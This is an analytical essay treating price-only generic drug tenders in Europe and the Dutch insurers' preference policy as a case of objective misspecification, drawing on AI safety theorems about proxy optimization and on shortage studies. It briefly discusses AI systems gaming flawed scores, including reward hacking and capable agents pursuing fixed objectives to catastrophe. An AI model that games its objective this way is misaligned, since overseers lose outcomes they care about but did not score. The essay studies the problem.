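# Price-driven drug tenders and medicine shortages as a case of objective misspecification

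## How price-driven drug tenders work, and what it means to misspecify an objective

In a drug tender, suppliers bid for a contract to deliver medicines, following rules that the buyer publishes in advance. Governments, health insurers and hospitals use tenders mainly for generic medicines, whose patents have expired and which several manufacturers may sell in interchangeable versions. Because these versions are treated as equivalent, buyers mostly compare prices, and the cheapest bidder often gets the whole contract. This has made old medicines very cheap. They also run short, some repeatedly, and manufacturers, regulators and politicians have argued for years over whether tendering is to blame.

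The buyer wants low prices and reliable delivery but chooses suppliers using a measure that reflects only price. AI safety researchers call it objective misspecification when pursuing such a measure leads to results that its designer would reject. Whether drug tenders are an example is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle because firms that would gain from higher prices funded much of the evidence.

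### From the ingredient plant to the ward

A chemical or fermentation plant, often in China or India, makes the active ingredient in an injectable antibiotic, the substance that produces its effect. A different firm often buys that ingredient, turns it into a sterile product, fills the vials and tests every batch. In the EU, a legally responsible specialist must certify each batch before it goes on sale. A wholesaler or the maker's own depot then ships the boxes to a hospital pharmacy, which supplies the ward.

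Any of these stages can stop, for example because an inspector finds contamination, a plant burns down or a port closes. Switching is slow because the marketing authorization (the licence to sell the medicine) names the ingredient plants the maker may use, and a regulator must approve any addition. A careful firm gets a second plant approved before it needs it. It may also hold several months of stock or keep a filling line partly idle. These measures give the firm supply resilience, the capacity to keep delivering, or to recover quickly, when a plant, an ingredient source or a route fails. Much of the cost recurs every year, and the vial looks the same whether or not the firm has spent the money.

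### One tender, from notice to retender

*Public Procurement of Medicines*, by Salcher-Konrad, Habimana and Vogler, distinguishes four ways of running tenders in Europe: a hospital buys for itself, several buyers team up voluntarily, a central body buys for a region, or a national body buys for the whole country. The same three researchers led a much larger study for the European Commission, *Study on Best Practices in the Public Procurement of Medicines* (Vogler, Salcher-Konrad and Habimana, 2022), which mapped how medicines are bought in 32 countries. It drew on literature, official contract notices, sales data, workshops, interviews and a survey with 58 responses.

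Suppose a hospital group needs the antibiotic. It estimates its use for the coming period and publishes a notice with the active ingredient, strength, dosage form, quantity and the rule for choosing the winner. In an open procedure, which accounted for 97% of the notices that Vogler and colleagues examined, any interested supplier may bid. To qualify, a bidder must hold a marketing authorization, meet manufacturing standards and show that it can deliver. A bidder gets no credit for exceeding these requirements. The group then compares the qualifying bids, announces the award and, unless a losing bidder challenges the decision, signs the contract.

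Contracts are short. Estonia, Hungary and Sweden typically tender hospital medicines every one to two years, and Portugal does so every year. The first delivery is often due less than 60 days after the award, according to *Generic Medicines Market Review 2025 Key findings* (2025) by Medicines for Europe, the trade association of generic makers. Yet a manufacturer needs at least around six months to supply a generic, according to the association's factsheet *A reform of EU public procurement rules is necessary*. If both figures are right, a bidder has to either start production before it knows whether it has won or divert stock from another country.

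The association also complains about volumes, but its accounts are inconsistent. According to the review, buyers frequently define minimum or maximum quantities but do not guarantee them. According to the factsheet, tenders in 69% of countries have neither a minimum nor a maximum quantity.

The contract may let the buyer charge a penalty if the winner delivers late or not at all. Vogler and colleagues report that buyers regard such failures as a major problem. When the contract ends, the group publishes a new notice. The losers can bid again if they still make the medicine and hold a licence to sell it in that country.

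### Price-only and scored awards, one winner or several

Under a price-only award, the lowest bid that meets the minimum requirements wins. A scored award adds up points for price and other criteria, such as delivery terms, packaging or stock. The EU legal term "most economically advantageous tender" (MEAT) can cover both kinds of award, since a buyer may legally define it by price alone. In Croatia's hospital tenders, price counted for 90% of the score, and delivery date and environmental criteria shared the rest. Norway's tenders for biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) give price 25%, environmental criteria 30% and the remainder to factors such as supply and available stocks, according to Medicines for Europe's *Biosimilar Medicines Market Review 2025 Key findings* (2025).

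The weights determine how much more a reliable supplier can charge and still win. If price is the only criterion, it can't charge any more than its rivals. Under one common formula, the lowest bid gets all the price points, and every other bid gets that maximum times the ratio of the lowest price to its own. With 90 points for price and 10 for everything else, a bidder with full marks on the rest beats a lowest bidder with none as long as its price is less than 12.5% higher (at exactly 12.5%, they tie, since 90 ÷ 1.125 + 10 = 90). With 25 points for price and 75 for the rest, the same bidder would win at any price.

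Buyers also choose between a single-winner tender, which gives one bidder the whole contracted volume for the contract period, and a multi-winner tender, which divides it among two or more. A single winner is easier to administer, and the prospect of the entire volume gives bidders a strong reason to cut prices. In a small country, there may be only one serious supplier. Dividing the contract keeps a second firm in the market, but as Vogler and colleagues note, the protection against shortages depends on how much of the market each winner has and whether one can cover for the other. If both winners buy their active ingredient from the same plant, a shutdown there would disrupt supply from both.

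### Why buyers chose price, and what they saved

Price competition suits generics because regulators have already judged the versions equivalent. The World Health Organization recommends tendering, provided that buyers also consider criteria other than price. Reported savings are large in some countries. According to figures that Vogler and colleagues collected, the central hospital buyers of Denmark and Norway paid on average 42.3% and 49% less than retail prices in 2021. Cyprus reported tender prices 50.7% below the lowest wholesale list prices in 2017, and one analysis there found that spending on the same volume of generics fell by 94.8%. Croatia saved about 1% on medicines and other hospital consumables in 2019.

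Most of these comparisons start from list prices, which a large buyer might never have paid in full. They also measure the combined effect of pooled volume and competition, so they do not isolate what the price-only rule contributed. The study's own data slightly favour scored awards, since approximate unit prices for cancer medicines, immunosuppressants and vaccines tended to be lower in countries that used them extensively. Vogler and colleagues present such results as exploratory, and this one compares country averages without controlling for wealth or anything else. Still, it does not support the idea that the savings depended on scoring only price.

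Buyers themselves gave more mundane reasons for using price alone. Price is the easiest criterion to assess and takes the least staff time, which matters to a hospital with nobody to design and mark a scoring scheme. Losing bidders can dispute a quality score in court more easily than a price. In small markets, extra criteria might disqualify the only suppliers available. Amgros, the Danish hospital buyer, found that adding environmental criteria left the number of bids about the same but made them much more work to assess.

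### What the 62%, the 84% and the 74% count

Three figures recur in the industry's papers, and all appear in the Medicines for Europe factsheet: 62% of tenders rely primarily on price, up to 84% are price-only, and 74% of countries use single-winner tenders.

The 62% comes from the Commission's study, for which Vogler and colleagues used 2008 to 2021 data from Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's online register of public contract notices. Buyers chose by lowest price in 62% of medicine procedures and by MEAT criteria in 24%; the register had no data for the other 14%. Excluding those, the lowest-price share would be 72%. Each procedure counts equally, whether it is a national vaccine purchase or one hospital's order. The researchers judged the contract values too unreliable to use as a measure of prices. Central government bodies must publish notices only for contracts above €144,000, and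 other buyers only above €221,000, so many small hospital purchases are missing. The 62% also averages fourteen years and mixes patented medicines with generics.

The factsheet's wording, "primarily on price", describes a wider category. It would include a Croatian tender with 90% of the weight on price, which the register would count as MEAT. The share of tenders decided mainly on price is therefore probably above 62%.

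The 84% applies only to cancer medicines. Medicines for Europe states this in *Mandatory security of supply criteria in procurement and pricing & reimbursement* (2025), but its *A bold Critical Medicines Act to secure critical medicines supply* (2025) omits the qualification and applies the number to "national procurement contracts" in general. The number is also weak evidence about how buyers treat generics, although the association cites it in papers about off-patent supply. Vogler and colleagues used cancer medicines to represent products of which many are still under patent, and drugs against blood clots as their example of strong generic competition. Where a patent leaves only one seller, a lowest-price rule has little effect on who wins.

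The 74% figure comes from a market review by the trade association Medicines for Europe and represents 20 of 27 countries. A country counts once whether it uses single-winner tenders for nearly everything or for a handful of products, so the figure doesn't show the share of contracts or volume. The *Bold Critical Medicines Act* paper gives 62% as the share of national contracts with a single winner, which looks like the lowest-price figure misapplied to single-winner contracts. Vogler and colleagues give no percentage for single-winner tenders, but write that one winner remains the default in most countries for at least some medicines.

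So price-only awards are the norm among large published procedures, and single winners are widespread. These figures can't be used to determine how much of Europe's generic supply goes to a single cheapest bidder. Tenders are also only part of the market. Medicines for Europe, citing the consultancy IQVIA, estimates that about 40% of medicines go through procurement, while most of the rest reach patients through reimbursement systems in which the state usually caps the price. Low prices may therefore play a large part in a pharmacy's shortage of a children's antibiotic even when no tender is involved.

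### Why shortage counts differ

A shortage is a period in which supply does not meet demand, but national registers count shortages differently. Germany's medicines agency counts an interruption of normal deliveries that is likely to last more than two weeks, or a jump in demand that the maker cannot meet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a shortage when demand or projected demand across the country exceeds supply. ASHP, the American society of health-system pharmacists, also includes supply problems that change how a pharmacy prepares or dispenses a drug, so its list tends to be longer than the FDA's.

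The number of shortages recorded depends as much on the unit counted as on the threshold. If two companies each sell an ingredient in three strengths and the only plant making it closes, a register that counts ingredients may record one shortage, while a register that counts each company's strengths separately may record six. Some registers rely on reports from manufacturers and others on reports from pharmacists, and a new legal duty to report can raise the count even if no more medicines are unavailable. These differences make comparing totals between countries close to meaningless. A trend within one register is better evidence if the reporting rules stayed the same. Even then, entries can differ greatly in seriousness, from a missing brand with five available substitutes to a missing cancer drug with none.

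### The proxy, the true objective and the claim

The true objective is what the buyer wants overall, in this case affordable medicines that are reliably available. The proxy objective is the measurable score that the buyer optimizes instead, in this case the price bid. An optimizer is any process that selects options by their score, such as an award rule, a firm that reworks its costs to win the next tender, or a trained AI system. Objective misspecification is a gap between the proxy and the true objective that makes optimizing the proxy produce results the designer would reject.

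A score can leave something out without being misspecified, as an invented example shows. Two makers each bid to supply 100,000 vials a year. Maker A bids €1.00 a vial. Maker B, which has a second ingredient source and a larger stock, bids €1.08, or €8,000 more a year. The chance of a serious supply failure in any year is 4% for A and 1% for B. If a failure costs the hospitals €500,000 in emergency purchases and harm to patients, B's lower risk is worth 3% of that, or €15,000 a year, and a price-only award goes to the wrong firm. If a failure costs €200,000, the lower risk is worth only €6,000, and the price-only award goes to the right firm.

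The buyer would struggle to use experience to tell these situations apart. Over a two-year contract, A has no failures 92% of the time and B has none 98% of the time. In most contracts, the hospitals see a lower price and no shortage.

The claim under test is that A's victory is typical and harmful. On this account, the award rule scores price, so competition removes reliability, which costs money and earns no points, and nobody notices the loss until something fails. This could happen through selection, if B loses, sells nothing to this buyer for two years and gives up the product, or through adaptation, if B drops its second source and returns with a bid of €1.00. The claim is related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A low price may once have been a fair sign of an efficient plant, but after several rounds of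 tendering it may equally be a sign that no supplier has a spare plant.

Even without points, a penalty can favour reliable bidders in a price-only award, because a bidder that expects to fail more often expects to pay more in penalties and has to raise its price. In the example, a penalty of about €267,000 per failure would cancel A's advantage. But that is more than two and a half times the annual value of A's contract, and few firms would accept such terms for a cheap generic. Medicines for Europe argues that disproportionate penalties already discourage bidders. The argument is self-interested, but this arithmetic gives it some support.

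The industry treats the claim as established. While lobbying over the EU's Critical Medicines Act, the trade association Medicines for Europe wrote that single-winner, lowest-price tenders are "direct drivers" of consolidation among suppliers. Its factsheet cites the European Commission's study as evidence that procurement affects the continuity of supply. The Critical Medicines Alliance, a Commission-created forum that includes manufacturers, likewise attributes shortages of older medicines largely to low profit margins, which discourage investment in robust manufacturing.

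Vogler and colleagues called the effect of buying practices on shortages unclear, described most of the evidence as anecdotal, and knew of no published work that had measured the effect. They checked annual sales data and found no noticeable difference in availability by award rule, but annual data can miss a shortage because a medicine that disappears for three months can still show sales for the year.

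## What happens to a quality the objective leaves out

Annual sales data could not show whether price-only awards cause shortages, and anyone looking for better evidence needs to know what such an effect would look like. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give one of the clearest accounts in an AI safety paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They asked when optimizing an objective that covers only some of what its designer wants does harm. They write about a human and a robot, but their mathematics does not depend on the optimizer being a machine.

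### The model and its translation into a tender

In the model, a list of L numbers describes the state of the world. Each number measures one attribute that the designer values, and more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some of them, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute k has a lowest possible value, b_k.

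The designer cannot specify all L attributes, so the optimizer gets a proxy that depends on only J of them (J < L). The optimizer then gradually changes the state, within the available resources, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the optimizer as a black box.

In a price-only tender, the proxy measures only price. It omits spare capacity, stock and a second ingredient source, among other attributes. A maker that spends a cent per pack on any of these cannot also take that cent off its bid.

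Minimum legal standards set the floor, b_k, which is high for some attributes and low for others. A maker can't lawfully save money by skipping sterility tests, but it can usually do so by relying on a single ingredient plant. An FDA-led task force concluded in 2019 that US manufacturing rules set only a minimum standard and that many makers don't build the more advanced quality systems that would catch problems early, according to FDAnews' *Drug Shortage Task Force Finds ‘A Broken Marketplace,’ Say Sharpless, Woodcock*.

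### Theorem 1

Suppose that the optimizer eventually settles on some state. Under Theorem 1, every attribute missing from the proxy is then at its minimum, b_k.

The optimizer finishes only when attribute k is at its minimum. If k were even slightly above that, lowering it a little would free some resources, and spending them on an attribute in the proxy would raise the score. The new state would also be feasible, so the optimizer would not have finished.

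A bidder that holds four months of stock when the contract requires one can likewise run down the other three and lower its bid by what they cost, which makes it harder to beat. It can do the same with anything else that costs money and earns no points. This holds however much the buyer cares about reliability, because the buyer's preferences affect the bidder's reasoning only through the score.

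Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad. If the floor is high enough, or the neglected attribute was not worth its cost, the buyer loses nothing that matters. The theorem shows what price competition leads to, but a separate argument is needed to show that the buyer would regret the result.

### When the buyer ends up worse off

Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which true utility must fall. The main one is compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that reach it and that the available resources allow, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction either exhausts the resources or pushes utility below that level. Diminishing returns are a typical reason. The other condition is that some neglected attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, then for any level of utility, however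 low, there is a floor low enough that optimizing the proxy ends below that level.

The damage from leaving out a quality may come late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but score only the first two. True utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly, while the proxy keeps climbing. Every other pair of attributes they tried eventually gave the same result.

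Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, re-examined these conditions. In one of his examples, two goods, x and y, cannot go below zero, and resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Suppose both goods start at 2, for a utility of 4. The optimizer can raise x to 4 without reducing y, which brings utility to 6. After that, it can increase x only by giving up y, and it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Utility is then about 4.25, which is still slightly better than the start because y cannot fall any further ("The lower bound rescues us," as Neth puts it). If both goods instead start at 3, the same optimizer lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25.

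So compactness alone does not show that a particular tender is harmful. It is also too demanding in one respect, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and the harm from one missing antibiotic is large but finite. Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds if some neglected attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. If the condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were.

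A drug buyer might well give up the present arrangement for the cheapest lawful supply of a painkiller with ten independent makers, even if that meant no spare capacity, a single ingredient source and only the stock the contract requires. The buyer would probably refuse the same trade for an injectable cancer drug with two makers and no substitute.

These results concern the long run and give no timetable. A weak optimizer may stop while true utility is still rising. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied AI agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. They note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed score have been benign. By analogy, even if a buyer's tenth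 price-only tender is a bad idea, the first may be a good one when makers have plenty of slack.

### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer needs one million packs a year. Supplier A, this time the more reliable firm, bids €1.00 a pack and has a 2% chance of an outage in any year. Supplier B bids €0.90 and has a 10% chance. An outage costs €3 million in emergency purchases, postponed treatment and harm to patients.

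Choosing B saves €100,000 a year but raises the risk of an outage by eight percentage points. At €3 million per outage, that added risk is an expected loss of €240,000 a year. B is therefore worse by €140,000 a year, but a price-only award still goes to B. The two suppliers are equally good when an outage costs €1.25 million, because 8% of that is the €100,000 saved. If an outage costs less than that, the price-only award picks the right supplier.

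B may once have looked just like A. Here is one way, also invented, in which it could have got from €1.00 to €0.90:

| B's position after each change | Bid per pack | Yearly outage risk | Price plus expected outage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | €1.00 | 2% | €1,060,000 |
| More efficient packing line | €0.97 | 2% | €1,030,000 |
| Smaller stock | €0.94 | 2.5% | €1,015,000 |
| One ingredient source instead of two | €0.90 | 10% | €1,200,000 |

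The first two cuts help the buyer, even the one that reduces stock. The last costs the buyer €185,000 a year. A price-only award rewards each cut by how many cents it takes off the bid, and a buyer that tracks only prices would count all three as successes.

The cost of an outage also depends on whether other makers can step in. It may be far less than €1.25 million if three of them can, and far more if they lost earlier tenders and stopped making the product. A rule that picks the right supplier in the first tender can therefore pick the wrong one in the fifth, even if the bids and risks are the same. The right choice also depends on whose costs count. A hospital group that pays for emergency purchases but not for harm to patients elsewhere might correctly conclude that B is cheaper for the group.

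### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. One is to have the optimizer take the full state into account and hold every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. A buyer could approximate this by requiring bidders to keep the stock, spare capacity and ingredient sources they had before the tender, and then awarding the contract on price. This protects only what the buyer can list and check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make an optimizer keep a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

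The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. At fixed intervals, the designer looks at the state and either gives the optimizer a new proxy or switches the optimizer off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an optimizer might wreck a neglected attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest course would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which gives up neglected attributes only as far as its gains require. The designer builds the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most true utility per unit of resource, and replaces them as that ranking changes. Each step then improves the outcome, provided the optimizer does not change the world faster than the designer can respond. The process reaches the best feasible state when both remedies are combined and the proxy is made up of the most and least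 valuable attributes at the margin.

Retendering lets a buyer update its rule. If stocks have shrunk since the last contract, the next notice can require larger stocks or award points for them. Retendering under the same rule only repeats the optimization against the same proxy.

Neth's main objection to updating is that the designer would have to measure every attribute, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He suggests a more modest strategy: optimize for a while, stop if things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that is hard to tell when outages are rare. By the time the buyer notices a problem, supplier A may have closed its production line. The model doesn't include this kind of loss, because its optimizer can always restore what it took away.

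Adding reliability to the score can also fail if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rate. Its example is an automated restaurant manager that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, the manager's best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not estimate how likely a designer is to choose one. A hospital tender that gives 90% of its points to price is a plausible candidate.

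### Workers with a task nobody measures

Economists published a closely related result thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay someone who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a homeowner hires a contractor to renovate a house and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail, and an hour spent on either task is equally tiring for the contractor.

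Any bonus for speed then leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. The best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach this result by assuming that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and, when no bonus is at stake, are willing to divide it as the client prefers. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores similarly argue that it takes time away from curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover.

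The result suggests that buyers should reward low prices less when they are worse at measuring everything else. Buyers who use price alone because it is the easiest criterion to assess do the opposite.

The effect also depends on whether the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a stronger reward for the measured task is desirable when working on one task makes the other easier. This could be true of some kinds of reliability. A modern plant that rejects few batches may be both cheaper to run and less likely to stop, and price competition would then favour it, whereas reserve stock and a second ingredient source mostly add cost. Price competition should therefore discourage these backups but may improve day-to-day operations.

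Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer does better to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A buyer can do something similar with stock by buying packs on price and paying someone else to hold a reserve. But it can't separate out a manufacturer's second ingredient source in this way, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks are inseparable.

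*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents and makes a milder prediction than Theorem 1. The agent's behaviour depends partly on its score and partly on what its designer wants, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the score drives that behaviour. If a quality has true importance w and weight r in the score, the agent acts as if the quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w. For an unscored quality, r is 0, so this value falls to (1 − λ)w. Unscored qualities get too little effort, but not necessarily the minimum. The shortfall is smaller when work on a scored quality also improves an unscored one.

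Drug makers have reasons to stay reliable, such as their reputation, other customers and contract penalties, so this version looks more realistic for a single firm. But a tender also selects among firms, and the maker that cares least about an unscored quality can bid lowest and win. Over several rounds, this selection could bring the market closer to the floor than any one firm would have gone alone.

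### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour, with incomplete contracts, which do not cover every situation. They argue that both have gaps for similar reasons. People cannot foresee every circumstance, working out and writing down more terms takes effort, and some people plan to revise the terms later. Contracts also leave out things that no court could verify, just as reward functions leave out goals that engineers do not know how to build in.

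Drug buyers face most of these problems. Limited staff time and fear of court challenges make quality requirements harder to draft and enforce. Quality is also hard to verify. According to the FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality*, American buyers know very little about the plant that makes a medicine beyond its compliance with manufacturing rules, so they cannot reward a better plant. Duke-Margolis (2023), a health policy institute at Duke University, likewise attributes purchasers' reliance on the lowest price partly to limited transparency and partly to payment policies. Both sources describe the expected effects of these incentives but do not measure them.

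Human contracts have support that a reward function lacks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, because of courts, reputation and conscience. A drug maker works under similar pressures, which is a good reason not to expect it to behave like the robot. But these pressures work best on visible damage. A maker that gives up its second ingredient source causes no visible damage at the time, and if the remaining plant fails three years later, the contract may already have ended.

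Economists sometimes recommend "selling the firm to the agent", so that whoever makes the decisions also bears the consequences. For a drug buyer, this means charging the supplier a penalty equal to the full cost of an outage, which is far more than the contract's yearly value. A supplier that would go bankrupt before paying the penalty has little reason to account for all of it when setting its price.

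### What to look for in the real cases

If drug tenders work as the model suggests, the evidence should show several things:

1. After a buyer moves to price-only awards, stock, spare capacity and the number of approved ingredient sources shrink towards whatever the law or the contract requires. Attributes that already have a high legal minimum, such as sterility, change little.
2. Savings appear first and shortages later, perhaps years later. An evaluation after one contract would find a success.
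3. Shortages increase more where price pressure is stronger, for instance after repeated rounds or when one winner takes everything, than among similar medicines that the same country buys in some other way. If shortages are equally common outside tenders, that counts against the claim.
4. When a buyer starts to require or score one attribute, that attribute improves and the others don't. Stocks might grow while ingredient production stays concentrated in one plant.
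5. The harm is greatest for medicines whose outages are expensive. Where many independent makers remain, price-only awards should mostly just save money.
6. Raising prices without changing the award rule does little for backups, because an unscored attribute earns nothing at a high price either.

The last prediction distinguishes misspecification from the industry's usual complaint that prices are too low. If higher prices alone bring back second suppliers and spare capacity, then thin margins were a bigger problem than the missing criteria. Both explanations could apply to the same medicine, since a firm that loses money on every pack may leave the market whatever criteria the tender uses.

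A real market may also break the model's assumptions. The model has one optimizer and one designer, but a single plant may supply dozens of countries. A small country's award rule would then have almost no influence on whether the maker qualifies a second ingredient source, although it might affect which country gets the last boxes in a shortage. Theorem 1 also assumes that the optimizer pushes the proxy as far as possible. Where only one or two firms bid, the winner can keep a comfortable profit margin and may or may not spend it on reliability.

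Some shortages would occur under any award rule, because an earthquake or a bad flu season can leave even a careful manufacturer out of stock. A few years of data from one country may show little besides these chance shortages.

The floor may also fail, because legal standards bind only the firms that keep selling, and in most markets no law sets a minimum number of suppliers. A losing bidder can drop the product, and so can a winner that bid too low. In Neth's example, the lower bound stopped the fall before it reached zero, but a medicine can lose its last supplier while every legal standard remains in force.

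## The Netherlands: insurers' preferred medicines and the dispute over cause

If price-driven buying causes shortages, medicines chosen by price should run short more often than similar medicines bought another way in the same country. The Netherlands seems well suited to this test because its health insurers choose most outpatient medicines by price, but not all. Shortage reports are about twice as common for the medicines they choose by price. Pharmacists and manufacturers paid for one major study of the policy and insurers paid for another, and the two sides still disagree about the cause.

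### How the preference policy works

Dutch insurers have run a "preference policy" since 2008. An insurer invites bids from the makers of interchangeable medicines, meaning those with the same active ingredient, strength and form. It then reimburses only the winning product, which is almost always the cheapest, according to Skipr, a Dutch health care news site. Hospitals buy their own medicines, so the policy applies only to medicines from community pharmacies.

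Insurers still reimburse a different brand for patients who need one on medical grounds. If the preferred brand is unavailable, the pharmacist can supply an equivalent and claim "logistical necessity", as Zorgkrant's *Niet-preferent middel door logistieke noodzaak gebruikt door 2,9 miljoen gebruikers* explains. Patients who want another brand for any other reason pay its whole price, not just the difference. Health minister Sophie Hermans defended this rule in answer to parliamentary questions in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Hermans, 2026). Manufacturers give an insurer a discount because it promises them all its policyholders as customers, and Hermans argued that letting patients pay extra for another brand would break that promise.

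*Grip op toenemende geneesmiddeltekorten* (2024), a report for the insurers by the consultancy Gupta Strategists, states that the policy covered 77% of outpatient volume in 2018 and 86% in 2023. Those figures count a whole group of medicines if even one insurer tenders it. The preferred products made up about 59% of volume in 2023. Because these medicines are cheap, the groups under the policy accounted for only 37% of spending at list prices, which exclude the insurers' confidential discounts. Skipr reported that the insurers' association, ZN, estimates the policy has saved a total of €800 million to €1 billion in recent years.

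### Where shortages are more common

The consultancy Berenschot studied the policy for the pharmacists' association KNMP, the generic makers' association Bogin and the association of brand-name drug makers. These clients would gain from a weaker policy, manufacturers through higher prices and pharmacists through less work. *Effecten van het preferentiebeleid op beschikbaarheid van geneesmiddelen* (Carp, Kraal and colleagues, 2018) combined KNMP's shortage register with prescription data, wholesale data and interviews. Preferred products' share of shortages rose from 8% in 2009 to 18% in 2016, and the consultants called a link with the policy plausible.

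That rise is weak evidence, because insurers were extending the policy to many more medicines. A larger set of preferred products will have more shortages even if each product is as reliable as before. But Carp and colleagues also concluded that shortages were relatively more common among preferred products than among others.

Carp and colleagues also analysed wholesale data, which gave a different result. They defined a delivery problem in these data as a month with no sales or a sharp fall in market share. Such problems were more common under the policy than outside it, but under the policy they were most common among products that insurers had not preferred. Carp and colleagues attributed this to patients using up the alternatives when they could not get the preferred product. But a product that has just lost a tender also loses market share, so this measure may count lost contracts as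 delivery problems.

Price competition among generics can't directly explain every shortage in those years. *Medicine shortages*, a study of 1,844 Dutch shortages reported from 2012 to 2015, found that 54.8% concerned the original manufacturer's brand. Some of those brands had presumably lost their patents and were competing with generics, so this figure only roughly indicates how many shortages fell outside that competition.

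Gupta Strategists used better data in its study for ZN, matching insurers' claims with a shortage register kept by SFK, a foundation linked to KNMP. SFK records a shortage when at least one wholesaler cannot deliver a product immediately, so many of the shortages it records never affect patients. Gupta weighted each product by its volume and by the number of weeks it was short, and calculated that 13% of volume was in shortage in an average week of 2023. Simply counting products gives 10%, and counting the full volume of every group with any product missing gives 55%.

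The report compared medicines in groups that at least one insurer tendered with all other outpatient medicines:

| Gupta Strategists' figures for 2023 | Under the policy | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume with a shortage report | 14–19% | 7–9% |
| Average length of a shortage | 13 weeks | 10 weeks |
| *Outcome, as a share of reported shortages:* | | |
| Pharmacies still supplied most of the usual amount | 48% | 57% |
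| An equivalent with the same ingredient, strength and form filled most of the gap | 36% | 12% |
| Another product with the same ingredient filled most of the gap | 4% | 11% |
| Too little of the ingredient was available | 12% | 20% |
| *Type of medicine:* | | |
| Generic share of volume | 87% | 10% |
| Share of volume with several makers | 93% | 11% |
| Average list price per daily dose | €0.22 | €2.32 |

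Insurers can point out that patients kept getting the same ingredient, strength and form in 84% of shortages under the policy, against 69% outside it. These figures include shortages in which the original product hardly became scarcer. The whole difference comes from equivalent products, which exist because most medicines under the policy have several makers.

The outcomes also make the gap in shortage reports look less serious. If the outcomes apply equally to volume, patients could not get enough of an ingredient for about 1.7–2.3% of volume under the policy and 1.4–1.8% outside it. This rough calculation suggests that much of the difference in reports is extra work for pharmacists and brand changes for patients.

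### Two different markets

The last three rows of the table give the main reason that doubled shortage reports do not show the policy's effect. Insurers tender off-patent medicines with several makers, so the medicines under the policy are cheap and mostly generic, while those outside it are expensive and mostly patented. Cheap generics may run short more often under any buying rule, for example because thin profit margins worldwide have left many makers dependent on the same ingredient plant.

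An invented example shows how large a gap the difference in generic shares could produce by itself. Suppose the policy has no effect, and 18% of generic volume and 7% of other volume has a shortage report whether or not the policy applies. With the generic shares in the table, reports would cover 16.6% of volume under the policy (0.87 × 18 + 0.13 × 7) and 8.1% outside it (0.10 × 18 + 0.90 × 7). Both numbers fall within the ranges Gupta found.

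Comparing generics only with other generics is an imperfect remedy, because generics outside the policy amount to only about 100 million daily doses a year, against more than 5 billion under it. Those outside are also unusual, because insurers often leave out groups with very low turnover, which manufacturers may already be close to giving up. Gupta reported the differences between the two markets but did not adjust for them.

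### Comparisons within the policy

Comparing products only among the medicines that insurers do tender avoids some of this problem. Preferred products and their non-preferred rivals had shortage reports about equally often, which is consistent with the policy doing no harm, but also with it harming both groups equally. The winner of a tender works with a thin margin, while the loser has no guaranteed sales and little reason to hold stock, and may run out when the winner fails to supply.

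Gupta also found that the number of groups with only one maker was growing, while the number with seven or more was shrinking. Groups with few makers did not have more shortages, and Gupta suggested that guaranteed sales might help makers prevent them. In *Werken aan het preferentiebeleid* (2025), the Dutch health ministry (Ministerie van VWS) later cited the report as research showing that guaranteed sales have this effect. That overstates the report, because Gupta had not tested the idea. Gupta's comparison also covers a single year, so it cannot show whether a group becomes less reliable as its makers leave. Nor does it account for the severity of shortages, which matters because no other maker in a one-maker group can fill the gap.

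Individual generic makers differed more. Among the largest, the share of volume with a shortage report ranged from 10% to 30%. Some of this variation may be bad luck with ingredients, but some probably reflects choices such as how much stock to hold. When awards depend only on price, the 10% maker gains no advantage from its better record. In its report, which insurers paid for, Gupta recommended that insurers make reliable supply an award criterion alongside price.

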